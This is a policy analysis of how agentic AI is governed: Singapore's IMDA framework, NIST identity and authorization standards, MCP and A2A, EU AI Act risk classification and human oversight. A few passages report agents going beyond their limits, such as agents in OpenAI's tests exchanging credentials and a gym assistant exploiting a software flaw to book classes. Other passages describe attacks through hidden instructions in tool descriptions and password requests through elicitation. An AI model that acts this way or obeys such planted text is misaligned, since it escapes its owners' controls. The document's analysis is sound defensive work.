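IMDA revised the framework after more than 60 companies commented on the first version. Several changes deal with agents that are part of a larger system. IMDA added risks that arise among several agents and made system complexity and third-party operation separate risk factors. It also distinguished companies that provide a platform for agents from those that build the finished product.

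The new version explains how to choose between built-in controls and prompts, and adds override rates and response times as checks on human approval. It also discusses lost skills in more detail and includes 14 case studies from companies and government bodies, and a summary of IMDA's advice on OpenClaw.

Another addition covers changes to an agent after launch. An organization should decide in advance which changes trigger a review and how thorough the review will be. Rewording a prompt may need only a quick check, while a new model or greater autonomy may need a full review. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment immediately. If the letting agency raised its agent's spending limit from 200 to 1,000 dollars, it should do more than a quick check.

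The contributors IMDA thanks are mostly companies and government agencies, so the revision is likely to reflect the problems of deploying agents better than the problems agents can cause for tenants, customers or job applicants.

### Weaknesses of the framework

The assumption that organizations control the agents they deploy is weakest when they buy those agents from a supplier. IMDA advises buyers to set out each party's responsibilities in the contract, and to ask for information about what the agent can do and for logs of its tool calls. If the supplier refuses, the buyer should find another supplier or limit what it uses the agent for. MSD is large enough to bargain with its suppliers, but a letting agency with ten employees would probably have to accept the standard terms or do without the product.

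The framework is voluntary, but deployers remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as lawyers explain on Conventus Law. In May 2026 the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied in writing that uses and safeguards were still evolving, but didn't say what would prompt the change. Asked about mandatory rules again in August, MDDI (2026) pointed to its July reply that the need for regulation depends on how organizations deploy AI, the harm it may cause and whether existing measures work (MDDI, 2026).

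There is a reasonable argument for waiting to legislate. Teo said in July that the errors and risks of agentic AI are "honestly not completely well understood", according to Singapore Law Watch's *Privacy and Data Protection Law*. IMDA can revise voluntary advice within months, as it did with version 1.5, whereas a law passed too early might lock in the wrong safeguards.

Singapore is moving faster in finance, where its central bank issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that set out how it expects all financial institutions to manage AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that they take effect a year later and cover AI agents. The central bank will therefore have expectations about how Bank of Singapore manages its agents, while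 Dayos can decide how much of IMDA's advice to follow.

The case studies are also weak evidence that the advice makes agents safer. Most are companies' accounts of their own systems, and companies have little reason to submit their failures. The measured results are mainly savings. Cyber Sierra, for example, reports that its agent cut the time needed to fill in security questionnaires from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. The company also admits that the agent gave inaccurate answers when it relied on expired documents, and explains how the team fixed this, but gives no error rate from before or after the fix.

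Companies included as case studies do not necessarily follow all of the advice either. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents in a system designed to have access to as much information as possible. This access helps the agents coordinate the work of different teams, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege. IMDA uses the case to illustrate stricter controls on an agent that talks to outsiders, and does not comment on the other agents' access.

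Dayos could collect better evidence without much difficulty, because it already audits its Tier 1 tickets. It could publish how many it checked and how many the agent got wrong. If it found no errors in a random sample of 300, it could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1%. At 600 automated tickets a month, that would still allow up to about six mistakes a month.

Outside testers could make such figures more credible. In October 2026 the government released a starter kit for testing agents (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms the same day, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The framework does not require deployers to hire one of these firms or to publish the firm's findings.

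## Technical standards for agent identity, permissions and communication

Under Singapore's framework, companies are expected to answer for their agents, which they can do only if they can tell which agent did what. Suppose a company lets its events manager spend freely on venues and caterers but wants to limit AI agents to 500 euros per booking. If an agent logs in with the manager's password, the payment system treats it as the manager and cannot apply the lower limit. The records will show a purchase by the manager, who may know nothing about it.

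An agent identity is a unique, verifiable credential that links an agent's actions to that agent and to a responsible person or unit. Least privilege depends on this credential because a system must identify which agent is making a request, on whose behalf and with what authority before it can decide what to allow. If several agents share one password, an engineer cannot revoke one agent's access without cutting off the others.

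Some limits work without agent identities. The company could cap every payment at 500 euros, whoever makes it, but then the manager could not hire a venue either.

### Where current identity systems fall short

The two main functions of an identity system are authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorization, which determines what that party may do. IMDA finds that current systems perform neither well for agents.

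Authorization systems typically grant fixed permissions in advance. That suits an accountant who needs the payment system every working day, but an AI agent organizing an event may need a guest list for only ten minutes. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how an organization can establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will have to do. It also asks how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent combines. A seating plan and an anonymous list of meals by seat may each be harmless, but together they could reveal a named guest's religion or illness.

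Authentication systems usually assume that each login belongs to one person, but an agent may serve many people with different permissions. If an events agent works for both the finance director and a temporary assistant, it should not use the director's access to answer the assistant's questions. When it writes one report for both of them, it is safest to include only information that both are allowed to see.

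Many people avoid these complications by giving an agent their own password. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* criticizes this habit because it leaves nobody clearly accountable. Running an agent under an employee's account on a local computer causes the same problem. Other agents use an API key, a fixed string of characters that lets a program use an online service. The key does not prove who is using it, and developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

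Sub-agents make the record even harder to follow. Existing technology lets a user authorize one agent to use one service. But if that agent calls the service through a second agent, the service often receives only the second agent's credential, as the software company Permit.io explains in *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*. The service may then be unable to determine what the user originally wanted or agreed to.

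### A delegation from manager to sub-agent

Suppose the events manager asks an agent to organize a workshop for 30 people and sets a budget of 6,000 euros, having decided that the 500-euro limit is too low for this task. The agent starts a catering sub-agent, which starts another sub-agent to compare prices. A sound record would show the following:

| Who acts | On whose authority | Permissions | Spending limit | Expiry |
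|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events manager | The company | Book venues and suppliers; read staff records | 20,000 euros per event | On leaving the job |
| Events agent | The manager | Make bookings for this workshop; read its guest list | 6,000 euros | Friday, 18:00 |
| Catering sub-agent | The events agent, for the manager | Order from approved caterers; read dietary needs without names | 1,500 euros | Wednesday, 18:00 |
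| Price-comparison sub-agent | The catering sub-agent, for the manager | Read approved caterers' price lists | None | After ten minutes |

Each entry should also give the agent's unique ID, its task, the time of the delegation and a link to the entry above. A digital signature can show that the named party issued the permission and that nobody has altered it since. An investigator could then trace a disputed lunch order back to the manager's original request.

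IMDA recommends much of this as interim practice while better standards develop. Every agent should have its own cryptographically verifiable identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. A central system should issue and track these identities so that the organization can remove those it no longer needs. The record should also show in what capacity an agent acted, since an events agent might book a venue on a manager's behalf one day and produce a routine report on its own the next.

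IMDA says permissions should normally be limited in scope and time, and not transferable. The events agent therefore should not lend its credential to the catering sub-agent, which needs a new and narrower one. If *P*₀ is the set of things the manager may do, and *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the permissions of the three agents in order, each set should contain the next:

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ *P*₃

This rule is not enough for money. If the events agent started five sub-agents with a limit of 6,000 euros each, none would have more authority than the agent itself, but together they could spend 30,000 euros. The system also has to add up the shares. If an agent has a budget *B*, has spent *s* itself and gives its sub-agents limits of *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, then:

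*s* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ *B*

After paying 4,000 euros for the venue and giving the catering sub-agent 1,500, the events agent has 500 euros left to spend or delegate.

Authority also has to shrink when circumstances change. If the manager leaves the company on Tuesday, the catering sub-agent should lose its permission at once, even though its own credential lasts until Wednesday. A system that checks only that credential would still accept an order. One solution is to issue credentials that last ten minutes and check the whole chain before renewing them, so the sub-agent could order for at most ten minutes after the manager leaves.

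IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves. But an agent can also have permissions that come with its role, as an employee does. This can lead to the confused deputy problem, where a temporary assistant, for example, might persuade an agent with access to staff records to look up something the assistant isn't allowed to see. The system therefore has to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's.

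### Standards that could carry the record

Developers can build part of this system with existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. The person approves the request, and an authorization server issues a token, a digital credential that the program presents to the service. NIST describes several standards that could work alongside OAuth:

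| Standard | Function | Use for the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program its own cryptographic identity | The booking system can verify that a request comes from the events agent |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Ties a token to a secret key | A thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Makes permissions more detailed | A token can allow catering orders up to 1,500 euros instead of any order |
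| Transaction Tokens | Would carry the terms of a request from one service or agent to the next | The payment system could see the manager's limits when a sub-agent pays |

Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions are possible today, but Transaction Tokens are still in development. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which publishes identity standards, told NIST that users expect the access management layer to provide fine-grained control of agents, but that this layer is still maturing.

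Consumers' agents are harder for a company to manage than its own. A hotel has little control over how a guest's agent identifies itself, and if the guest has shared a password, the hotel may mistake the agent for the guest. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for signing in without passwords, is looking at credentials that bind an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the identity industry is also trying to link an agent's identity to what it is authorized to do. The organizations involved include GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers.

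### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, launched the initiative on 17 February 2026 to help agents work securely for their users and with one another. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three pillars:

- Industry-led standards: NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, writes voluntary guidelines and promotes US leadership in international standards bodies.
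- Community-led protocols: NIST works to remove barriers between agent protocols, while the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects.
- Research: NIST studies agent authentication and identity, and develops security evaluations.

Two consultations fed into the initiative. CAISI's request for information, which closed on 9 March, covered how to secure agents in general. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues covered identity and authorization and was open for comment until 2 April. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

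The concept paper proposes a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. The project would cover how to identify agents, authorize them, link them to the people who delegate to them and log their actions. It would also cover how to track where an agent's prompts and data come from. For example, a company could use that information to stop an agent from making any payments after it has read an email from an unknown sender.

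Booth and colleagues initially limit the project to agents that organizations use internally, such as office assistants, security agents and coding agents. This makes the project manageable, because an organization can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. The initial scope excludes external agents from untrusted sources. If a caterer's agent contacted the events agent to renegotiate the price, the project would not at first cover how to identify the caterer's agent or limit its access.

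NIST's planned AI overlays for its security catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, would be more specific. One volume would cover both single agents and multi-agent systems. It comes last of five in the schedule that NIST (2026) published in January. Drafts are to continue through 2026 and 2027, and final versions of all five are due in 2027.

By December 2026, the work on agents had produced more consultation than finished guidance:

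| Work | Position |
|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | Closed on 9 March |
| Identity and authorization project | Summary of comments and an online resource hub released; form of the project undecided |
| Guidelines on protecting tokens | Final since 15 September |
| Blog series on agent identity | Posts in August and October |
| Taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems | Draft open for comment until 18 December |
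| Control overlays for agents | Planned, with the final version due in 2027 |

The token guidelines, which NIST (2026) wrote to help organizations keep tokens away from attackers, are the most immediately useful item. They apply to online identity in general, so a company still has to work out what they mean for an agent that starts its own sub-agents. The October blog post, by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, turned from bad habits to principles of design. On its project page, the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre invites comments on a rolling basis and has not decided whether to build a demonstration. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

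Meta Intelligence, a technology website, reported that NIST planned to release an AI Agent Interoperability Profile in the last quarter of 2026. The profile does not appear in NIST's launch announcement, on its initiative page or on the NCCoE's project page. Companies therefore have no good reason to delay their own work while waiting for it.

### What MCP and A2A standardize

Developers have moved faster on communication than on identity. Without a common protocol, connecting 10 agent products to 50 tools could take 500 connectors, one for each pair. If they all support the same protocol, developers need only 60 implementations, one for each product and tool.

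Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides such a format for tools. Suppose a caterer runs an MCP server. The events agent's software requests a list of the server's tools and receives each tool's name, plain-language description and required inputs. The model can then call the ordering tool as it would any other. MCP relies on OAuth for access to protected services.

Google's Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) covers communication between agents. An agent's owner publishes an "agent card", a machine-readable description of the agent's skills, its address and the ways to log in. The events agent could use these cards to find a hotel's agent and request a room. The hotel's agent could ask whether the guests need tables, report progress and return the booking. Neither side has to reveal its agent's memory or internal tools.

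Neither protocol determines whether an action is wise or what the manager would have wanted. The other party also provides the descriptions, so a dishonest supplier could exaggerate an agent's skills on its card or hide instructions for the model in a tool description. A successful login to the hotel's system shows that the events agent may use it, but not that the manager has approved a non-refundable booking. Developers have to add information about that approval and make sure the receiving system checks it.

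MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which is used to request more information from the user during a task. The events agent could use it to ask whether lunch should be hot or cold. But someone could misuse it to ask the manager for a password, and the agent could then impersonate the manager. According to NIST, the protocol's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information. The agent's software still has to block such requests, because an attacker will ignore the warning.

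Companies are also creating protocols for payments. IMDA lists separate agentic commerce protocols from OpenAI, Google and Alipay, so a shop may have to support several before all its customers' agents can buy from it.

### Agent IDs and shared infrastructure

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identification that would work beyond a single company. Each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, would have an ID, and those who deal with the instance could get information about it. The paper compares this to aircraft, where an investigator may need to identify a particular plane and also learn about others of the same model. A hotel could use an agent's ID to find out whether the agent has a safety certificate, and whom to contact if it makes the same booking 40 times.

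A second paper by Chan and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), extends the idea to shared systems outside the agents. Some of these would attribute actions to agents and their users. Others would shape how agents interact, for instance by giving them separate channels from human users. A third group would help people detect and reverse harmful actions. For example, if the hotel kept every agent's booking provisional for an hour, the manager could cancel a mistake without paying. The company cannot arrange this without the hotel's cooperation.

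An agent ID is of little use if an attacker can operate without one. Hotels and shops would have to refuse unidentified agents, or at least give them fewer rights, and they may hesitate while most customers' agents have no ID. A shared scheme is therefore more likely to start with payments or other transactions in which the seller already demands proof of identity.

The OpenID Foundation's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025) is closer to current engineering practice. It argues that existing standards can secure relatively simple agents within one organization, but that harder problems arise when agents cross organizational boundaries, work without a user present or delegate to other agents. It recommends that an agent act openly on a user's behalf instead of impersonating the user. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published principles and design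 patterns in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (March 2026).

### The danger of surveillance

A record that links every action to a person can help investigators, but it can also help employers or governments monitor people. If someone's assistant used the same permanent ID everywhere, a pharmacy, an insurer and a bookshop could combine their records of that person. The Berkeley researchers raise a similar concern about detailed activity logs, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), another paper by Chan and colleagues, discusses the risks to privacy.

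An assistant could use a different ID with each service, while the organization that issued the IDs kept the link to the user and disclosed it only for a justified investigation. A pharmacy would then know what the assistant bought but not who its user was, unless the user had to prove their identity for a prescription, and the issuer would not see the purchases. Services could also let unidentified agents read public pages and require an ID only for actions such as booking a room.

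These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it. Services may still be able to match records by delivery address or payment card, and the issuer becomes an attractive target for attackers. Booth and colleagues invited comments on how long an ID should last. A temporary ID reveals less about a user but makes it harder for a hotel to recognize an agent that has already caused trouble.

### Standards written by industry

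NIST wants standards for agents to be "industry-led", and its initiative also aims to cement US dominance in AI. Large companies can afford to send engineers to many standards meetings, and they may favour designs that suit their own products. Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud already offer identity systems for agents. If banks accepted only agents with IDs from a few large suppliers, a small developer might have to buy an ID from a competitor.

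But the lack of a standard also favours large companies. A caterer with ten employees cannot write a separate connector for every agent its customers might use, but a large platform can persuade others to adapt to its format. Open protocols reduce that advantage. Google has moved A2A, and Anthropic has moved MCP, to bodies under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, so neither company formally owns the protocol it created.

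Open protocols do not guarantee open access to the market. Anyone may be free to implement MCP, but a bank can still choose which IDs to trust. A better test of fairness is whether a small supplier that meets published requirements can get its agents accepted at a reasonable cost, and appeal if they are rejected. NIST could include these conditions in its guidelines, but the guidelines are voluntary, so the bank could ignore them.

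### Identified agents can still do harm

In the Five Eyes agencies' procurement scenario, the agent that made the fraudulent payments was genuine. A record showing that the request came from a minor tool would have stopped the fraud only if the payment system had a rule to reject such requests.

Agents may also find ways around their permissions. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit a software flaw or use credentials that someone forgot to revoke. In OpenAI's tests, agents exchanged credentials with one another. Tying each credential to a secret key makes such exchanges harder, provided the agent cannot read or share the key. Companies also have to find and remove old credentials throughout their systems, including those unrelated to agents.

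Even a perfect chain of delegation may not show that an action was what the user intended. Suppose the catering sub-agent orders 30 lunches from an approved caterer for 1,400 euros, but for the day after the workshop. Its identity is valid, the price is under its limit, and the record correctly traces the order to the manager. The company can easily identify which agent made the mistake, but none of these checks catches the wrong date.

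## Should duties follow an agent's use or its powers?

The main frameworks call for stricter safeguards for riskier agents, but they differ on what makes an agent risky. The EU AI Act bases risk mainly on the purpose for which a provider sells a system. The Five Eyes agencies focus mainly on an agent's privileges and the sensitivity of its task, while the Berkeley researchers grade its autonomy. Singapore's IMDA considers the use, access to data, reversibility, autonomy and other factors. Dhiman finds a similar split among the general frameworks between the Act, which assigns risk in advance from a list, and NIST, which expects an organization to assess risk in context and keep reassessing it.

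Suppose a manufacturer uses two agents. Its procurement agent reads suppliers' emails, signs contracts and pays invoices of up to 20,000 euros each without approval. Its ranking agent reads job applications and ranks the candidates for recruiters. The ranking agent cannot send messages, change records or use the web, and a recruiter makes every decision.

### The two agents under the AI Act

Both agents are AI systems. If neither does anything Article 5 bans and neither is part of a regulated product, their classification depends on Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

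The Act required the European Commission to explain the classification rules by 2 February 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May.

Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's draft describes a tool much like the ranking agent, which scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who can override it. The Commission considers the tool high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the recruiters' decisions.

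The provider could still claim an exception under Article 6(3). There are four, and the ranking agent fits none of them:

- A narrow procedural task, such as sorting files into fixed folders. A ranking goes further because it judges the applications.
- Improving work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a finished text. The agent ranks candidates before a recruiter has assessed them.
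- Detecting patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher. The agent works on live applications.
- A preparatory task, such as indexing documents. The Commission does not count a specific recommendation or evaluation as preparation.

The exceptions also never apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. A system that predicts who would do a job well is clearly profiling.

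The provider also cannot escape the high-risk category just by requiring the recruiter to approve the result. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, although it can, for example, help show that a task is merely procedural.

The procurement agent is probably not high-risk, since Annex III does not cover general purchasing. The entry on credit scoring applies only to natural persons, so it does not cover an agent that checks a supplier company's finances. The employment heading, however, covers the selection of self-employed people, which could include freelance suppliers.

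A footnote in the draft addresses this overlap. A tool for evaluating tenders is not high-risk merely because a sole trader might submit a tender, but it may be high-risk if it effectively evaluates or selects the person rather than the proposal. Whatever the size of the contract, the procurement agent would therefore not be high-risk if it compared three designers' quotes on price and delivery date, but it could be if it compared the designers' careers.

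Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Annex III itself mentions evaluating candidates and not paying suppliers, so the final guidelines are unlikely to reverse either result.

### The two agents under the other instruments

| Instrument | Procurement agent | Ranking agent | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Purpose outside Annex III | Employment use with no exception | Ranking agent |
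| Five Eyes guidance | Broad privileges; payments are hard to reverse | Narrow privileges, but sensitive personal data | Procurement agent |
| Singapore's framework | Riskier on scope of actions, reversibility, autonomy and external access | Riskier on sensitive data | Probably the procurement agent |
| Berkeley profile | High autonomy, since it pays without approval | Lower autonomy if recruiters work closely with it | Usually the procurement agent |
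| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The company estimates the likelihood and size of each harm | The same | The company decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The risk assessment should cover lost money | The impact assessment should cover unfair rejections | The company decides |

Technical protocols such as MCP do not rank agents by risk.

Singapore's result depends on the weights, which IMDA leaves to each company. If a company gave one point for each factor on which the two agents differ, the procurement agent would score four and the ranking agent one. The ranking agent would score higher only if sensitive data had more weight than the other four factors combined.

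Read literally, the Five Eyes agencies' strictest rule would exclude both agents, because it allows agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Judged by privileges alone, the two agents differ greatly, because the procurement agent can commit the company's money while the ranking agent can only produce a list.

Ordering agents by autonomy is less stable. If a manager had to approve each payment, the procurement agent's autonomy level would fall even though its access to the bank account stayed the same. A ranking agent that worked through 5,000 applications overnight could then have the higher level. A rule based on autonomy alone could therefore place a harmless agent above a dangerous one.

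The frameworks also treat human approval differently. It lowers an agent's autonomy level under the Singapore and Berkeley frameworks but has almost no effect on the agent's classification under the Act. Each approach suits its purpose, because a company choosing its own safeguards has good reason to take genuine review into account, while a regulator has to consider that some providers would add an approval button just to avoid the law.

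### The case for use

A company already has a strong incentive to protect its own bank account, but less reason to worry about a good applicant whom its software wrongly ranked 60th, since it can hire someone else and the applicant may never find out. The Commission bases its case for regulating recruitment on this imbalance. Hiring decisions affect people's careers and livelihoods, and employers know far more than candidates about the job, the market and the candidates themselves.

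Classifying by use also separates systems with the same powers. Under the draft guidelines, software that ranks candidates for an employer is high-risk, but software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is not. Both may simply read documents and produce a list. The difference is that the jobseeker controls the second system and sees its advice, while the employer controls the first.

Basing duties on use also gives providers more legal certainty. A provider has to classify its product before sale, when it knows the product's intended use but not what access each customer will grant. If the classification depended on permissions, a customer's administrator could make the product high-risk by connecting it to a bank account. The provider could not repeat its conformity assessment every time a customer did this.

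The weakness of this approach is that the list may be wrong. Dhiman cites critics who argue that the Act can misjudge risk because it classifies systems by the list rather than by the measured probability and severity of harm. An agent whose purpose falls outside Annex III can have access to all of a company's money without becoming high-risk under that annex. According to the European Commission, the estimate when it proposed the Act in 2021 was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it, but this was before agents built on language models came into wide use.

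### The case for powers

An agent's purpose describes what its provider wants it to do. An attacker or a mistake can make it do something else, and its permissions then limit the damage. If an agent can spend at most *c* euros per payment and make *n* payments a day, and staff take *t* days to notice a problem, the direct loss is at most:

*c* × *n* × *t*

For the procurement agent, with ten payments a day and three days to notice, the limit is 20,000 × 10 × 3 = 600,000 euros.

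If a company could avoid the strictest duties by granting its agents less access, it would have a financial reason to practise least privilege. The Act doesn't create this incentive, because removing a permission changes an agent's classification only if it also changes the agent's purpose.

An inspector can also check an agent's permissions more easily than its purpose. The manufacturer's payment system will show whether an agent can transfer money, but a provider may describe its product's purpose differently in the manual and the advertising.

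Some of the best-known incidents support basing duties on an agent's powers. The gym assistant and Amazon's coding agent Kiro both caused harm, although Annex III covers neither booking a fitness class nor writing code.

But classifying agents by their powers misses the harm that occurs when people act on an agent's output. The ranking agent cannot spend anything, so the formula gives a loss of zero. If 20,000 people applied in a year and the agent wrongly ranked 2% of them too low for an interview, it would still harm 400 applicants. The employer could delete the ranking in seconds, but that would not give those applicants the interviews they missed. A test of reversibility therefore has to consider the people affected as well as the computer system.

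The formula also assumes that the controls work. The gym assistant exploited a software flaw to book classes its owner was not entitled to, so a list of its official permissions would have understated what it could do.

The Act does take powers into account for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. The Parliament and the Council added the chapter on these models during negotiations over the Commission's original proposal. But the duties based on capability fall on the laboratory that develops the model, not on the manufacturer that gives an agent access to its bank account.

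### Assistants with no fixed purpose

Duties based on use are hardest to apply to a general assistant. A software company might sell one that can read files, browse the web, send emails and, if the user connects an account, make payments. One customer might use it to plan trips, while another pastes in 50 CVs and asks for the best five candidates.

Since terms of service alone cannot exclude the second use, the European Commission's draft leads to different results in three cases:

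| What the provider publishes | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The terms forbid hiring, but the website shows a recruiter sorting CVs | High-risk, because the example promotes the forbidden use |
| Everything presents the assistant as suitable for any office task | High-risk, especially as hiring is a feasible and foreseeable use |
| The terms, manual, advertising and technical documents all clearly exclude hiring and other high-risk uses | Probably not high-risk |

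In the second case, the assistant's abilities affect its legal position because they help determine which uses are foreseeable, so the draft doesn't fully separate use from powers.

Consistently ruling out CV ranking protects the software company better than it protects job applicants. A small employer may ignore the manual and rank CVs anyway. The employer could then become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, without any right to the software company's technical documentation.

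It is unclear whether a single request to rank CVs changes an assistant's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a customer becomes a provider. Technical blocks would not fully prevent CV ranking, because an employer could ask the assistant to sort "documents" by years of sales experience without mentioning a job.

A rule based on powers would handle payments better. The strictest duties could begin when the user connects a bank account, however the agent is advertised. But it would miss the CVs, because pasting them into a chat requires no new permission.

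### Combining use and powers

Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field in which it works, the kinds of outside action it takes, and whose rights those actions affect. These factors cover both use and powers, but the paper is a guide to existing laws and does not set out how a regulator should combine the two.

A single score would combine use and powers badly. Suppose a regulator rated each from 1 to 3 and multiplied the ratings. The ranking agent would score 3 × 1 = 3 and the procurement agent 1 × 3 = 3. An agent with a moderately sensitive use and moderate powers would score 2 × 2 = 4, more than either. Averaging the ratings would give all three a score of 2.

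The regulator could instead use whichever rating is higher. Both of the manufacturer's agents would then be in the top class, but the same duties would apply to both. The company would have to set payment limits for an agent that cannot make payments, and test an invoice agent for bias against job applicants.

It makes more sense to keep the two ratings separate and attach different duties to each:

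| | Narrow powers | Wide powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary use** | Basic duties. Example: an agent that summarizes meetings | Spending limits, least privilege and a way to stop the agent. Example: the procurement agent |
| **Use that affects people's rights** | Tests for bias, notice to those affected and a way to challenge decisions. Example: the ranking agent | Both sets of duties. Example: an agent that ranks applicants, rejects them and deletes their files |

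Autonomy could then determine how closely a company has to watch an agent within each category.

This arrangement would also answer much of the objection about legal certainty. The provider could be responsible for the duties that follow from use, because it chooses the purpose, and the deployer for those that follow from powers, because it grants the access. If the manufacturer raised the agent's payment limit, it would have to review its safeguards, but the provider's conformity assessment would remain valid.

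A binding version would need clear thresholds. Singapore can let companies judge for themselves because its framework is voluntary, but a company facing a fine needs to know in advance which duties apply. A law might apply the stricter duties to any agent that can spend more than 10,000 euros a day without approval, or permanently delete data that other people rely on. It would have to consider what an agent can actually reach, since a coding agent that can delete only its own test files has little power to do harm.

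Companies could try to avoid a threshold by dividing the work among several agents. The rule would therefore have to add up the limits of agents that work together, much as the Commission's draft assesses linked agents as one system.

The main drawback would be the added work for companies that now have few duties under the Act. A small shop might have to document and test an agent that only reorders stock, and if the threshold were low, it could go back to ordering by hand. Setting the threshold well would require better evidence of how often such agents cause serious losses.

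### What incident data would show

Counting reported incidents would not settle which approach predicts harm better. A deleted database or a missing payment is easy to notice, while a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether an agent ranked them unfairly. Incident counts are therefore likely to overstate the importance of an agent's powers.

Discrimination often can be detected only in large samples. If younger applicants have a 10% chance of an interview and equally qualified older applicants have an 8% chance, an auditor would need about 3,200 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No individual applicant and few small employers would have that much data.

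A fair comparison would classify agents before anything went wrong. Researchers could record the use, permissions and autonomy of several thousand agents, follow them for a year, and measure serious harm per 10,000 tasks. They would need audits of decisions about people as well as reports of accidents. They should report financial losses and violations of rights separately, because a combined total would depend on the monetary value they assigned to harms such as a lost job.

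If agents with wide powers caused much more harm than others even in ordinary uses, that would support extending duties beyond Annex III. If audits found that read-only agents often treated people unfairly in hiring or credit, that would support the Act's emphasis on use. Both could be true, which would strengthen the case for separate duties.

The Act's reporting system will not provide this comparison. It requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but does not require this of the provider of an ordinary procurement agent. A regulator that relied on those reports could conclude that serious harm mostly comes from uses in Annex III, simply because providers of other agents did not have to report it.

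## Can people supervise agents at the speed they act?

All the main frameworks call for human oversight but differ on what it should involve. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make effective oversight possible. NIST lets each organization define oversight. The Five Eyes agencies want people to approve high-stakes actions, and Singapore's IMDA adds ways to check that reviewers still pay attention. The Berkeley profile sets triggers for review, which come too late according to the critique on Stanford Law School's site. Each approach depends on a person recognizing a bad action in time, but an agent can take hundreds of actions an hour.

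### What Article 14 requires

Suppose a city's benefits office buys an agent that reads housing benefit applications, requests missing documents, updates records, and starts or stops payments. Annex III of the Act covers systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, so the agent is high-risk and Article 14 applies to it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In particular, the staff who oversee it must be able to:

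- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure

The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

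Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule has exemptions for law enforcement and border control. The benefits office could therefore let its agent work for an hour without approvals, provided staff could follow what it was doing and step in. The article also sets no measure of effective oversight, such as the share of errors staff should catch.

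The AI Act's requirement on automation bias is modest. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that providers have to enable awareness of the bias, and that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for reducing it between providers and deployers. Awareness may not be enough, because an official who knows about the bias can still approve the 200th request of the day without reading it.

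### Stopping an agent halfway

Gardhouse and Oueslati object that halting an agent is less straightforward than the stop button requirement implies. An agent that places orders or makes payments may do things nobody can undo, and there may be no clearly defined safe state to return to.

The benefits agent, for example, moves a family to a new benefit by closing the old claim and then opening the new one. If an official stops the agent between the two steps, the family receives nothing. The provider can prevent this by making the software complete both steps or neither. But software cannot recall a letter that has reached a claimant, or undo an eviction that began because the rent did not arrive.

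Speed makes the problem worse. At 600 actions an hour, the agent acts every six seconds, so if an official needs two minutes to notice a mistake and press the stop button, the agent takes another 20 actions. The button therefore works well if the agent is editing draft letters, but badly if any one of those actions could cut off a family's income.

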